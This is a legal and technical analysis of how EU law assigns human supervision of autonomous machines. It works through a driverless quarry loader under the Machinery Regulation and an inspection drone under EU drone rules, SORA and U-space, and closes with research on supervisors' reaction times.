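An autonomous machine must meet one or both of two conditions, according to the risk assessment: it works in an enclosed zone with perimeter protection, or it carries devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. A manufacturer might argue that an enclosed zone makes supervision irrelevant, because if the machine shuts down when anyone opens the gate, there is nobody inside to hurt. This argument is plausible for a warehouse aisle but weaker for a quarry, where a falling rock can knock down part of the fence and a loader can spill its load over it.

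Mahler describes the Regulation's method as "meta-regulation", meaning that the law governs how companies regulate themselves. The Regulation combines this with a firmer rule on fences and sensors: the manufacturer chooses between them, but an inspector can check that the machine has at least one. Mahler suggests that hospital transport robots could stay in the pharmacy or laboratory wings, while robots in corridors and waiting rooms would need to detect people.

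The rule on supervision sets no minimum, so a manufacturer could conclude that its machine needs no supervisory function. Driverless operation alone does not require outside assessment, so nobody else might examine that conclusion before the machine went on sale. An authority could still challenge it later, perhaps after an accident.

The Commission's official guidance is late but may narrow the meaning of the phrase. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 11 November 2026, the Commission's editorial group was still finalising its notes on autonomous mobile machines. The Commission had published four chapters of its guidance, including those on seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The complete guidance was due by the end of the year, but it will not be legally binding.

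### Machines that change their own behaviour

In a recital, EU lawmakers describe machines that perform defined tasks in structured surroundings but can learn new actions and become more autonomous. The Regulation calls this "self-evolving behaviour" and does not specify how it must arise. Mahler reasonably infers that the phrase covers machine learning.

The design requirements cover any control system with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The rules on outside assessment are narrower and apply only if the learning system performs a safety function. If a loader learned only how to fill its bucket faster, its manufacturer would have to meet the design requirements but would not need an outside assessment of the learning system.

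Besides recording safety-related decisions, such a control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space" and allow it to be corrected at all times. The manufacturer of any machine must also set the limits of its safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could be hazardous, even during a learning phase. For example, the loader may learn a better digging angle, but it may not learn to delay braking because workers usually step aside.

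Mahler points out that the movement space poses a practical difficulty because the user often decides what a robot does and where, and both change. In a quarry they change constantly, because each blast moves the rock face. Someone has to redraw the loader's boundary, but the Regulation does not specify who. The supervisor cannot do it through the supervisory function, which allows only stopping, starting and moving the loader to safety.

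The person who redraws the boundary of a machine's working area may influence safety more than the supervisor does. If a shift manager extends the area across the path to the canteen, the control system is supposed to prevent the hazardous change, but it may be unable to detect that people walk there. Mahler leaves such problems to future standards. A standard could require the manufacturer to set an outer limit and let the user choose any area within it.

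The Regulation does not name the person who corrects the machine either. Mahler compares the correction requirement with Article 14 of the AI Act and takes it to mean that people can interrupt or correct harmful actions. But the Regulation refers to correcting the machine "to maintain its inherent safety", and elsewhere in Annex III inherent safety concerns design, as opposed to added guards and warnings. Correction may therefore mean resetting or retraining a loader that has learned something unsafe.

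Correcting the loader is work for an engineer, probably the manufacturer's. An engineer can hardly be on call every minute, so "at all times" must mean that the loader never reaches a state in which nobody could correct it. Until the engineer arrives, the supervisor can stop the loader. The Regulation also requires the machine to be able to keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload, so an authority could later find out what the engineer changed.

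### Workplace law and the missing driver

Once the loader is in use, Directive 2009/104/EC on work equipment applies to the quarry company. Its rules on site traffic and workers on foot apply whether or not the loader has a driver. If the work requires people on foot, the employer must protect them from injury. Only the rule that limits driving to trained workers depends on who counts as a driver.

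If courts borrowed the Machinery Regulation's definition of a driver, a supervisor would usually not qualify, because a driver is responsible for the machine's movement and guides it. The doubtful case is a supervisor who moves the loader to a safe position. This is hard to call driving if the supervisor only chooses "return to bay" and the loader finds its own way, but the case is much stronger if the supervisor nudges the loader backwards with a joystick while watching a camera.

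The directive's definition of "use" covers the supervisor more easily, because it includes starting and stopping equipment. The employer must therefore train a supervisor who can start a loader remotely, whether or not this counts as driving. If the equipment poses a specific risk, the employer must also restrict its use to the workers who have that task, so other staff with access to the control room, such as cleaners, must not start it.

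This training doesn't have to resemble a driver's. A good loader driver knows how the machine behaves on wet ground, which is useful in a control room, but may never have had to judge distance from delayed video. The directive doesn't specifically require either skill, though Member States could do so in national law.

### Crossing a public road

A loader that crosses a public road between two parts of a quarry is subject to another set of rules. *Regulation (EU) 2025/14* (2025) creates a common approval system for working machines that travel on roads occasionally or regularly, "with or without a driver". It covers self-propelled machines with a top design speed above 6 and up to 40 kilometres per hour. *New regulation on non-road mobile machinery published in EU Official Journal*, by the construction equipment association CECE, says the regulation applies from 29 January 2028. It does not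 apply to machines that reached the market before then.

Member States normally may not obstruct machines that comply, but they may ban a machine from their roads, or refuse to register it, because of its fully automated driving system. A driverless loader with EU-wide approval could therefore still be banned from a Member State's roads. The same exception covers machines that are too large or heavy, as EUR-Lex's *Safety rules for mobile work machinery on roads* explains. For machines used mainly in quarries, manufacturers can also choose a national approval scheme where one exists.

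The scope of the exception is not quite clear. An announcement of the provisional deal, reposted as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Safer roads & safer workers*, described "fully automated" machinery as driverless and remotely operated. But a person still controls a remotely operated machine, and would count as its driver under the Machinery Regulation. A recital to the road regulation lists automated driving systems and remotely operated ones separately, as subjects for possible future technical requirements. Keeping the terms separate seems better, since a government might accept a loader that a person steers across the road by video but refuse one whose software determines when to cross.

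The road regulation covers machinery without a driver, but largely leaves it to national traffic law to determine who must be in charge on the road. The supervisor does not automatically fill that role. The Machinery Regulation's requirements on travelling and braking apply without prejudice to road traffic rules, so a supervisor who may lawfully start the loader in the pit might have no authority to send it across the road. The simplest solution is often to put a licensed driver in the cab for the crossing.

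### Standards for trucks, earth-moving and farm machines

Engineers have international standards for several kinds of driverless machine:

- ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as those that carry pallets in warehouses. It has requirements for detecting people and for preparing the zones in which the trucks operate. It does not apply to areas open to people who are unaware of the hazards.
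- ISO 17757 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining, and is the closest fit for the loader. It extends to the systems and infrastructure that support the machines, and includes guidance on using them safely.
- ISO 18497 covers farm machinery. Its 2024 edition has separate parts on design principles, obstacle protection, autonomous operating zones and verification.

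A driverless machine's safety depends on the site as well as the machine, a problem that these standards address and the Machinery Regulation mostly leaves alone. A loader can have excellent sensors and still be dangerous if its route passes a blind corner where workers step out of a shed. The limit on ISO 3691-4 also reflects this dependence, since the standard suits a warehouse with trained staff but not Mahler's hospital corridor full of patients and visitors.

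A standard that describes how to prepare a site does not by itself oblige anyone to prepare it. The presumption of conformity covers only the Machinery Regulation's requirements, which concern design and construction. It does not make the parts of a standard on staffing or site traffic binding, although those parts can guide an employer and can become binding through national law or a contract.

A manufacturer also cannot assume that an existing standard covers point 3.2.4. The 2019 edition of ISO 17757, for instance, appeared four years before EU lawmakers created the supervisory function. The Commission's guide may not help. According to IBF Solutions, the plan is to limit it to general standards, partly to make it easier to keep up to date. That would leave out the standards for driverless trucks, earth-movers and farm machines, which are all machine-specific.

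### One loader, from design file to first shift

Suppose a manufacturer designs a new autonomous loader for sale in 2027, and a quarry company buys one that will stay off public roads. The rules require different people to be involved at different stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Design file | Assess the risks, choose between a fence, sensors or both, and decide whether supervision is relevant | The manufacturer |
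| Conformity assessment | Show that the loader meets the requirements | The manufacturer, with a notified body if a learning system performs a safety function |
| Instructions | Describe the intended travel and working areas and the danger zones, and state any training needed | The manufacturer |
| Installation | Inspect the equipment before first use, if its safety depends on how it is installed | A competent person under national law |
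| Site preparation | Make traffic rules and protect workers on foot | The employer |
| Setting the boundary | Enter the area where the loader may work | Nobody named |
| Staffing | Train the workers who will use the loader | The employer |
| Start of shift | Activate the supervisory function and start the loader | The supervisor, or an automatic start if this is safe |
| Alert | Look at the situation and stop the loader or move it to safety | The supervisor, though the Machinery Regulation imposes no duty to respond |
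| Repair | Enter the zone and fix the loader | A worker whom the employer has designated and trained |
| Correction | Undo unsafe learned behaviour | Nobody named |

Nearly every duty before the shift begins falls on a company. The manufacturer's engineers make the decisions recorded in the design file, but the law holds the manufacturer responsible and does not require a particular engineer to sign off the supervisory function. The supervisor's role is the only one for an individual that the Machinery Regulation creates specifically for autonomous machines, and the supervisor has had no part in those decisions.

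The quarry company may also combine the roles. Its shift manager could be the person in charge of the site under the quarry directive, redraw the loader's boundary after a blast, start the loader, and then drive a van to the far end of the pit with a tablet. The product rules seem to allow this, because the surveillance may be remote and non-permanent and a tablet can receive alerts. Workplace law might not allow it if the employer's risk assessment shows that a person driving a van can't respond safely.

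At twenty to eleven, the tablet shows an alert that the loader is tilting near an edge. By law, the manufacturer must have designed the system to send that alert, show the manager a complete view and accept a command to stop. The manager has to pull over, work out from the picture whether the ground is giving way, and decide whether to stop the loader where it is or move it, which might save it or tip it over.

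If the loader falls and injures someone below, investigators will have to consider the roles of one named supervisor and several companies. Ståhl and Romani argue that when new technology creates new risks at work, those who design, make and deploy it should be accountable, not workers. The Machinery Regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for the loader's design. It describes the supervisor as "responsible for the supervision" of the machine but does not specify what that requires, so a court would have to look to national law and the manager's job description.

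## The remote pilot and autonomous drone flight

EU drone law is more specific than the Machinery Regulation about what the person in charge of a machine must do. It lists the tasks that the remote pilot, who is responsible for a drone's flight, must perform before take-off and during the flight. It also allows flights in which no remote pilot can intervene, so someone or something else has to perform those tasks.

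### Three regulations for one flight

If the quarry company wants a drone to inspect the road bridge its lorries use, three EU regulations could apply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) covers who may fly, where and with what permission. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945 covers the drone's design and relies on CE marking for most smaller drones. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664 covers traffic services in "U-space", airspace where drones must use a set of digital services.

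The operating regulation connects the other two. It requires most drones to comply with the design rules. For the simplest flights, a drone's class label determines how close to people it may fly. The regulation also lets Member States set geographical zones with their own conditions, and U-space airspace is one such zone.

Most of the duties fall on the unmanned aircraft system (UAS) operator, the company or person that runs the drone. In the Machinery Regulation, an "operator" is an individual who works the machine, so "operating organisation" is a clearer name for the drone company.

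Manufacturers put one of seven class labels on drones that meet the corresponding design requirements:

| Label | Maximum take-off mass | Where the label allows flight |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g | Over people, but not crowds |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or limited impact energy | Near people, without planning to fly over them |
| C2 | Under 4 kg | At least 30 m from people, or 5 m in low-speed mode |
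| C3 | Under 25 kg | Well away from people and built-up areas |
| C4 | Under 25 kg | As for C3 |
| C5 | Under 25 kg | First standard scenario: within sight, over ground the organisation controls |
| C6 | Under 25 kg | Second standard scenario: beyond sight, over controlled ground in a sparsely populated area |

The labels mostly sort drones by potential harm rather than by autonomy. The exception is C4, which suits traditional model aircraft and excludes automatic control modes, apart from help with stability and a preset response to a lost radio link. A drone that flies a programmed route therefore could not carry the C4 label.

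On 18 September 2026 EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published proposals to change both the operating and the design regulation. DroneXL (2026) had reported in June that a draft was circulating in the industry. According to *Réglementation européenne* (Fred, 2026), on the French drone site Helicomicro, the proposals would lower the registration threshold from 250 to 100 grams and require remote identification on all drones in classes C0 to C4. Identification helps the police find out who is flying a drone, but doesn't improve that person's supervision of it. A smaller change would allow manufacturers to let the pilot of a C0 drone choose its height limit instead of fixing it at 120 metres, as long as the drone gives the pilot clear information about its height.

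### Able to intervene, unable to intervene

The operating regulation defines "autonomous operation" but not "remote pilot", a term it uses throughout. The design regulation defines "remote pilot". The United Kingdom kept the design regulation after leaving the EU, and *Article 3*, published by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, reproduces the definition.

| | Remote pilot | Autonomous operation |
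|---|---|---|
| Where | Article 3(27) of Regulation 2019/945 | Article 2(17) of Regulation 2019/947 |
| What it means | A human being responsible for the safe conduct of the flight, who either works the controls or, if the drone flies automatically, watches its course while "remaining able to intervene and change its course at any time" | An operation in which the drone "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene" |

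Both definitions depend on whether the pilot can intervene, not on how the drone chooses its route. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Drones and Legal Uncertainties* (Hartmann, Jueptner and colleagues, 2022) describes a drone that is flying to inspect a bridge and climbs to avoid a ship. If the pilot can still call the drone back, the flight is not legally autonomous, however advanced the drone's avoidance system is. A much simpler drone that follows a fixed line and accepts no commands after take-off is flying autonomously.

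EASA does not always keep to this distinction. Its *FAQ n.116448* describes fully autonomous drones as flying without the *need* for a pilot to intervene, whereas the regulation refers to a pilot who is not *able* to intervene. An inspection drone that never needs a pilot to intervene but always allows it meets the first description but not the second. Nawaz (2022), in *Autonomy*, quotes an Australian definition that, like the regulation's, depends on whether the pilot can intervene.

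A flight is harder to classify when the drone loses its radio link and flies home by itself. The pilot cannot intervene, so the flight seems to match the definition of autonomous operation during the return. The UK CAA's guidance, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, excludes this case because the return is a pre-programmed emergency procedure. This is sensible, since otherwise a lost link could turn any automatic flight into an autonomous one. But it means that classification depends on the kind of flight the organisation planned as well as on whether the pilot can intervene.

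The definition of autonomous operation refers to "the remote pilot", even though someone who cannot intervene while a drone flies automatically does not meet the definition of a remote pilot. The phrase probably means the person who would have been the pilot on an ordinary flight.

Nawaz argues that self-operating drones challenge the EU's oversight regime because its definition of the remote pilot is problematic, its treatment of autonomous operations is paradoxical, and its design rules are inadequate.

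### A pilot who only watches

According to a summary of a 2024 talk, Nawaz objected that the definition may allow a "less meaningful presence" of the pilot. The text supports this objection. A person can qualify as a remote pilot without touching the controls, provided that they monitor the drone's course and can change it. The definition sets no standard for how closely they must watch, how well they must understand the automation or how many drones they may monitor at once.

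This matters more as drones fly themselves more often. In Flight Safety Australia's *The unseen hand*, an expert says that people still fly most civilian drones and make decisions throughout the flight, but that the industry is "one or 2 steps" into a move towards people supervising them instead.

The definition of a remote pilot is best read as only identifying the pilot, whose duties are set out elsewhere. In the operating regulation's middle risk category, which would cover most supervised inspection flights beyond the pilot's sight, the pilot must avoid any risk of collision with a manned aircraft and discontinue the flight when continuing may endanger people, animals, property or the environment. A pilot who has stopped paying attention cannot reliably do either. The required competencies include managing the drone's flight path and automation, situational awareness and workload management.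 The pilot must also not fly when unfit through fatigue.

The requirement to be able to intervene "at any time" is also stricter than the "non permanent" surveillance in the Machinery Regulation, because a remote pilot who leaves the controls even briefly can no longer intervene.

This reply shows that the law does not accept a purely nominal pilot, but not that a pilot who tries to comply will be able to. Under the first standard scenario, a pilot may operate only one drone at a time, but no such general limit applies to flights that need an individual authorisation. A company could propose one pilot for six drones, and the national authority would have to decide whether that person could discontinue two flights at once. Nawaz is therefore right about the definition, but less clearly so about the regime as a whole, because an authority can add requirements that the definition lacks.

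The definitions of autonomous operation and remote pilot also leave a gap. Suppose the person on duty has only a button that stops the motors and releases a parachute. That person can intervene, so the operation is not autonomous and the organisation must designate a remote pilot. But it is doubtful whether bringing the drone down this way counts as changing its course. If it does not, the flight needs a remote pilot and nobody on duty qualifies. Adding a command to turn back or land elsewhere would solve the problem.

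### Sharing out the pilot's tasks

For an ordinary flight that needs authorisation, the organisation must designate a remote pilot. For an autonomous operation, it must instead ensure that "responsibilities and tasks" are properly allocated during all phases of the flight, especially the tasks that the regulation otherwise gives to the pilot. Nawaz considers this provision paradoxical and potentially redundant.

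Most of the work before take-off causes no difficulty. Someone at the quarry company can check the flight zones, inspect the drone, confirm that conditions match the permission and inform air traffic services. Software could do some of this too.

The tasks during the flight are harder to allocate. Someone or something must keep the drone within its authorised limits and away from manned aircraft and emergency responses, and must discontinue the flight if it becomes dangerous. If a lorry crashed on the bridge after take-off and an air ambulance was on its way, a human pilot would turn the drone round. No pilot can intervene in an autonomous flight, so the drone would have to detect the emergency itself or receive a warning automatically.

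A dispatcher might instead send the drone a new no-fly zone that makes it turn back. But that would be intervening to change the drone's course, so the dispatcher would look very much like a remote pilot. If someone in the operation can still perform the pilot's most important task, the operation is probably not autonomous in the legal sense.

The best defence of the provision is that it separates the task from the responsibility. The regulation does not specify to whom or what the organisation must allocate the tasks. The drone's own systems can avoid the helicopter, while the organisation must ensure that they can and is responsible if they fail. On this reading there is no contradiction. The provision is also not redundant, because without it the organisation would have to designate a pilot for every flight.

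The provision is still poorly worded because it uses one verb for both tasks and responsibilities, although a machine can perform a task without being able to hold a responsibility. It also leaves open whether the organisation must name a person for each responsibility or may keep them all itself. A better text would list the tasks that onboard systems may perform and require a named person for the rest. The organisation could then know before applying whether an engineer who approved the avoidance software had taken on part of the pilot's role.

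The rules allow autonomous operation only for some flights. For the lowest-risk flights, the organisation must always designate a remote pilot, and the standard scenario for flights within sight requires the pilot to be able to maintain control unless the radio link fails. Hartmann and colleagues place the pilotless inspection drones in their project in the middle category, which requires prior authorisation. An authority will therefore normally examine an autonomous flight before it takes place, and can refuse permission if the applicant cannot explain convincingly how the operation would deal with an air ambulance.

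### The same drone in different categories

EU drone law is operation-based, meaning that duties depend on what the drone is used for, where it flies and how risky the flight is. A Commission document reproduced by EU Monitor calls this a "risk-based operation-centric approach". The operating regulation sorts flights into three categories.

Flights in the open category need no prior permission. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within 120 metres of the ground and, with few exceptions, remain in the pilot's sight. It may not fly over crowds, carry dangerous goods or drop anything. The category's three subcategories reflect how close to people drones with class labels C0 to C4 may fly.

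A flight that breaks any of these limits normally falls into the specific category. The organisation assesses the risks, proposes measures to reduce them and applies to the national aviation authority for an operational authorisation. The two main ways to avoid a separate application are to declare that it will follow a standard scenario or to obtain a light UAS operator certificate, which may allow the organisation to authorise its own flights once the authority has approved its safety management.

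The certified category covers the highest-risk flights, such as those carrying passengers. The drone and the organisation need certificates, and the remote pilot needs a licence "where applicable". An authority can also move a flight into this category if it considers that the flight would not be safe enough without these requirements.

A drone's category can change from one flight to the next. If the quarry company's pilot stands on the riverbank and flies a 3-kilogram C2 drone along the bridge, keeping the required distance from people, the flight is in the open category. If the pilot flies the same drone from an office two kilometres away, the flight is in the specific category because the pilot cannot see the drone. The drone is mechanically no more dangerous, but a pilot who cannot see the sky around it loses the simplest way to notice a low-flying helicopter.

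This approach allows requirements to fit the risk, but it also creates repeated paperwork. An authorisation covers specified operations and conditions, and the company can't transfer it to another organisation. To use it in another Member State, the company must show that country's authority how it will deal with local risks. EASA considers the present system too strict for many routine flights, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA seeks industry feedback on simplifying authorisation rules for low risk operations*. Nawaz also wants lawmakers to revisit the operation-centric approach, but out of concern for oversight.

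### An inspection flight through SORA

Article 11 of the operating regulation lists what a risk assessment must cover and requires a target level of safety equivalent to that of manned aviation. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. SORA is not legally binding, but EASA publishes it as an "acceptable means of compliance", which *The Governance of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (Pagallo and Bassi, 2020) classes as soft law. As with a harmonised standard for machinery, an organisation may use another method but then has to show that it works.

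EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) introduced the current version, SORA 2.5, in September 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules* (2026) reports that EASA's June 2026 compilation of the drone rules incorporates this version. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) allowed new applications under version 2.0 until 31 March 2026. Norwegian authorisations last two years, so some flights there could still rely on version 2.0 assessments into 2028.

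Suppose the quarry company's inspection drone is 1.2 metres across, weighs 8 kilograms and has a top speed of 20 metres per second. It takes off from the depot and flies automatically to the bridge, two kilometres away, at a height of 60 metres. A remote pilot watches from the office and can redirect the drone. The route passes scattered houses, and its most densely populated part has about 300 people per square kilometre.

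SORA sets a drone's initial ground risk class from its size, its speed and the population density below. The class is 5 for a drone between one and three metres across, flying over an area with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre. The company can lower this to 4 by showing that most people along the route will be indoors or in vehicles, which would protect them from a drone this small.

The air risk scale runs from ARC-a, where the drone is very unlikely to meet a manned aircraft, to ARC-d, where the risk is highest. A flight below about 150 metres in uncontrolled airspace is in ARC-b over a rural area and ARC-c over an urban one. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) treats any area outside a populated area and outside the traffic zone of an aerodrome as rural. A populated area is one substantially used for residential, commercial or recreational purposes. The company argues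 that a few houses do not make an area populated, and the authority agrees.

The company must still avoid the aircraft that do fly there. Since the pilot can't see the sky around the drone, SORA requires some other way of detecting traffic. At ARC-b, the system is only expected to detect roughly half of the aircraft that come near. A receiver for the position signals that many aircraft transmit might be enough if the company also has a procedure for descending quickly.

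Ground class 4 and ARC-b together give a "specific assurance and integrity level", or SAIL, of III on a scale from I to VI. The level determines how robustly the company must meet each of 17 safety objectives. At low robustness the company can usually declare that it meets an objective. Medium robustness requires supporting evidence, and high robustness requires a competent third party to check it. The objectives themselves also become more demanding as the level rises.

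The table shows some of the objectives at SAIL III and at the levels on either side:

| Safety objective | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent operating organisation | Low | Medium | High |
| Sound operational procedures | Medium | High | High |
| Trained remote crew | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Competent designer and producer | Not required | Low | Medium |
| Automatic protection against human error | Not required | Low | Medium |
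| Controls and displays that suit the crew | Low | Low | Medium |

**Containment.** The company must also show that the drone is unlikely to leave its planned airspace. The strength of evidence required depends largely on what lies next to the route, so a full sports stadium nearby would make permission harder to get even if the drone never flew over it.

If the company fitted a parachute and had good evidence that it reduced the force of an impact, the ground class would fall to 3 and the flight to SAIL II. The pilot would then need less rigorous training and the company would no longer need outside validation of its procedures. But if the authority decided that the houses made the area urban, the air risk would rise to ARC-c and the flight to SAIL IV. The parachute would not change that level, because it does not reduce the risk of colliding with a helicopter.

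SORA's risk classes do not depend directly on how autonomous the drone is. If the company removed the pilot's ability to intervene, the drone would weigh the same and fly over the same population, so the flight could still be at SAIL III. SORA does, however, give credit for ways the pilot reduces risk. For example, a crew that can watch the ground ahead and steer around people can lower the ground risk class by one, and a pilot who can see the surrounding sky can detect other aircraft. An organisation that removes the pilot loses these credits unless its systems do the same job. This is a sound way to treat oversight because it values the pilot for reducing particular risks, but it gives little guidance on who takes over the pilot's other tasks.

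### What the designer owes the pilot

Nawaz's third challenge is that the design rules are inadequate, and the 2024 talk proposes bringing designers more explicitly within the rules. The most direct requirement about the pilot's equipment is in the operating regulation, Regulation 2019/947. An organisation flying in the specific category must use a drone whose "Man Machine interfaces" minimise the risk of pilot error and do not cause unreasonable fatigue. This duty concerns design but falls on the company that uses the drone, here the quarry company, which can choose a different model or complain to the manufacturer but can't redesign the screen.

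The class labels place duties directly on manufacturers, who must provide, for example, low-battery warnings and, for several classes, alerts about restricted airspace. These features help a pilot fly safely, but Article 14 of the AI Act requires much more of a system's design. The bridge drone may have no class label, since a flight under an individual authorisation does not generally need one.

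SORA partly addresses Nawaz's concern. It has separate objectives for protecting the flight from human error, recovering from such errors and checking that the controls and displays suit the crew. The demands increase with risk, and an authority can refuse permission if the evidence is poor.

The example shows how limited this is for ordinary inspection work. At SAIL III, a third party must validate the company's procedures, but the company may evaluate the controls and displays by inspection or analysis, without testing whether pilots notice a fault on the screen. SAIL IV requires a demonstration or simulation. It would be better to require this at SAIL III too for flights on which the pilot mostly watches, because a display that looks clear in a design review may still fail to attract the attention of a pilot who has watched many uneventful flights.

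Hartmann and colleagues also argue that when a drone can adapt its behaviour and its surroundings vary widely, the number of possible behaviours becomes too large for current engineering practice to manage, and the human operator can no longer predict what the drone will do. If the bridge drone loses satellite navigation and switches to its internal sensors, for example, the pilot needs to know that it has switched and how inaccurate its position estimate could now be. The general duty to minimise pilot error could cover this information, but it doesn't specifically require it.

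Nawaz's objection is therefore strongest for low and medium risks. When the risk is high, certification includes a close examination of the designer, but the University of Oslo's *Drones may soon fill our city skies, warns researcher* reports Nawaz's finding that important certification mechanisms are missing. *Safe integration of civil drones*, the Peace Research Institute Oslo's summary of Nawaz's doctoral project there, concludes that redefining key terms and improving the design rules would largely address the problems, though law can play only a limited part in making self-operating drones safe.

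### Traffic services without controllers

Nawaz (2025) explains in *Europe wants the sky full of drones* that U-space relies on automation because it is meant to handle many more aircraft than human controllers could. Regulation 2021/664 requires four services in U-space airspace: network identification, information about airspace restrictions, flight authorisation and traffic information. Private companies can provide these services.

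If the bridge were in U-space airspace, the quarry company would submit its flight plan to one of these providers. The provider's software would compare the plan with flights it had already authorised and refuse it if it conflicted with any of them in space and time. This flight authorisation is separate from the operational authorisation, through which the aviation authority allowed the company to do this kind of work. The software would check whether the airspace was free for the particular flight at ten past nine.

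During the flight, the traffic information service would report the known positions of nearby aircraft. The regulation then requires the operating organisation to act to avoid a collision. So software separates the drones before take-off, and the people or systems flying them remain responsible for reacting to events after that.

A remote pilot in U-space therefore has fewer arrangements to make but more information to interpret. The pilot has no controller to ask whether the helicopter on the display is really descending, and depends on data from companies they may have no contact with. If a helicopter is missing from the display because its signal has not arrived, the pilot still has a duty to avoid it but lacks the information needed to do so. Nawaz warns that meaningful human involvement remains a concern in automated environments like these.

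Where U-space lies within controlled airspace, human air traffic controllers can still close part of it to drones temporarily so that a manned aircraft can pass.

The traffic rules suit pilotless flights better than the operating rules do. The operating rules in Regulation 2019/947 make a remote pilot responsible for avoiding manned aircraft, so an organisation that has no pilot must reallocate that duty. The traffic rules in Regulation 2021/664 make the organisation itself responsible for responding to traffic information, whether a person or an onboard computer makes the drone turn.

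Hardly anyone flies under these rules yet. In *U-space Light*, the Spanish aviation lawyer Ramírez (2026) counted one limited U-space area in the EU and only three certified service providers in June 2026, more than three years after the regulation began to apply. He blames unresolved questions of liability as well as complicated procedures. The regulation requires service providers that rely on one another to agree how to divide liability between them, but sets no common standard for doing so. There is also no equivalent of an airliner's flight recorder that could show whether the helicopter's position ever reached the pilot's screen.

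EU rules published in July 2026 extend mandatory reporting to more drone and U-space incidents, according to Unmanned Airspace's *European Union updates incident mandatory reporting mechanism, extending drones and U-space coverage* (2026). These reports will help authorities find recurring faults, but they do not preserve all the data an investigator would need after a collision.

EASA has also proposed a lighter form of U-space, in which Member States could start with only some of the mandatory services where drone traffic is light enough that flights don't need to be separated in advance (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category*, 2026). In *EASA proposes U-space Light* (2026), FLARM, a company that sells collision-avoidance technology, welcomes the removal of the mandatory flight authorisation service, which it had long criticised as fragile.

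The proposal would probably make U-space easier to introduce, but it would also give some work back to the pilot. Two companies could send drones to the same bridge without software checking their plans against each other. Conflicts should be rare where there are few drones. When one arose, the pilot would see the other drone approaching on the traffic display and have to decide whether to turn before the routes crossed.

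## What a supervisor can do in the time available

A remote pilot can turn a drone away from another one, and a supervisor can keep a tilting loader from tipping over, only if the intervention is fast enough.

An intervention has seven steps, of which the supervisor performs only four.

| Step | How it could fail with the loader |
|---|---|
| The machine detects trouble | A sensor takes a person for a shadow |
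| The alert arrives | The radio link is slow, or drops out behind a rock wall |
| The supervisor notices | After two quiet hours, the supervisor is looking at something else |
| The supervisor understands | The camera shows that the loader is tilting, but not how close the wheels are to the edge |
| The supervisor decides | The software suggests a dirty sensor, and the supervisor accepts this without checking |
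| The supervisor gives the command | The supervisor is busy with another loader, or stops the wrong one |
| The machine responds | The loader takes several metres to brake, or stops somewhere unsafe |

If any step fails, so does the intervention, and a delay at one step leaves less time for the rest.

### Alerts that come late or never

A supervisor who is not constantly watching a machine depends on it to detect when it is in difficulty. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two cars with driver-assistance systems on a closed track in China. The tests recreated the conditions of two real accidents, one on a bend and one at roadworks, in which the drivers had received no warning from their cars. Neither test car prompted the driver to take over in any run, although the cars gave other warnings in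 some.

The test was small, with two drivers and three runs of each scenario. The cars' manufacturers also expected the driver to pay attention, so a machine designed to run without a driver should do better. But it still can't warn of an obstacle it hasn't detected.

An alert also takes time to travel. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American self-driving vehicle companies, gives average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no established limit for remote assistance, in which a person advises the vehicle without steering it.

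An intervention is delayed both while the alert travels to the supervisor and while the command travels back. Motional, one of the seven companies, reported delays of 300 milliseconds from vehicle to assistant and 80 milliseconds in the other direction, probably because video takes more data than a short instruction.

### Noticing after a long wait

People are poor at watching for rare events. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* describes a classic experiment by the psychologist Mackworth in which people watched a simulated radar display for infrequent signals. Their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes. Attention can decline sooner on busier tasks. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* reports declines in two experiments that lasted only about 12 minutes.

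Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of a long session. Twelve volunteers aged 24 to 31 supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Its altitude, speed, heading and flap readings drifted constantly, and at intervals of 8 to 92 seconds one of them changed sharply for three seconds. The volunteers then had to judge whether the autopilot had followed a rule.

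The volunteers reacted more slowly after longer gaps, and in about a tenth of trials they did not respond at all. Their task was harder than answering an alarm because they had to spot the change themselves and remember the previous one. But they never waited much more than a minute and a half, while a reliable loader might run for hours without needing intervention.

Automation seems to make the problem worse, though not always by much. In *Mind the road*, a driving-simulator study, people responded slightly more slowly to hazards over time when the car partly drove itself, but not when they drove manually. Neither the time spent driving nor the type of driving had a significant effect on its own. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a 2026 review, includes slower responses when automation handles routine work in its list of controllers' attention failures.

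This evidence favours the Machinery Regulation's approach, in which the supervisor responds to alerts, over constant watching. It gives less support to drone law, under which a remote pilot may spend a whole automatic flight watching the drone's course in case something goes wrong.

### From the first reaction to a safe manoeuvre

The most thorough measurements of human response come from self-driving cars that prompt the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Researchers usually measure takeover time from this prompt to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

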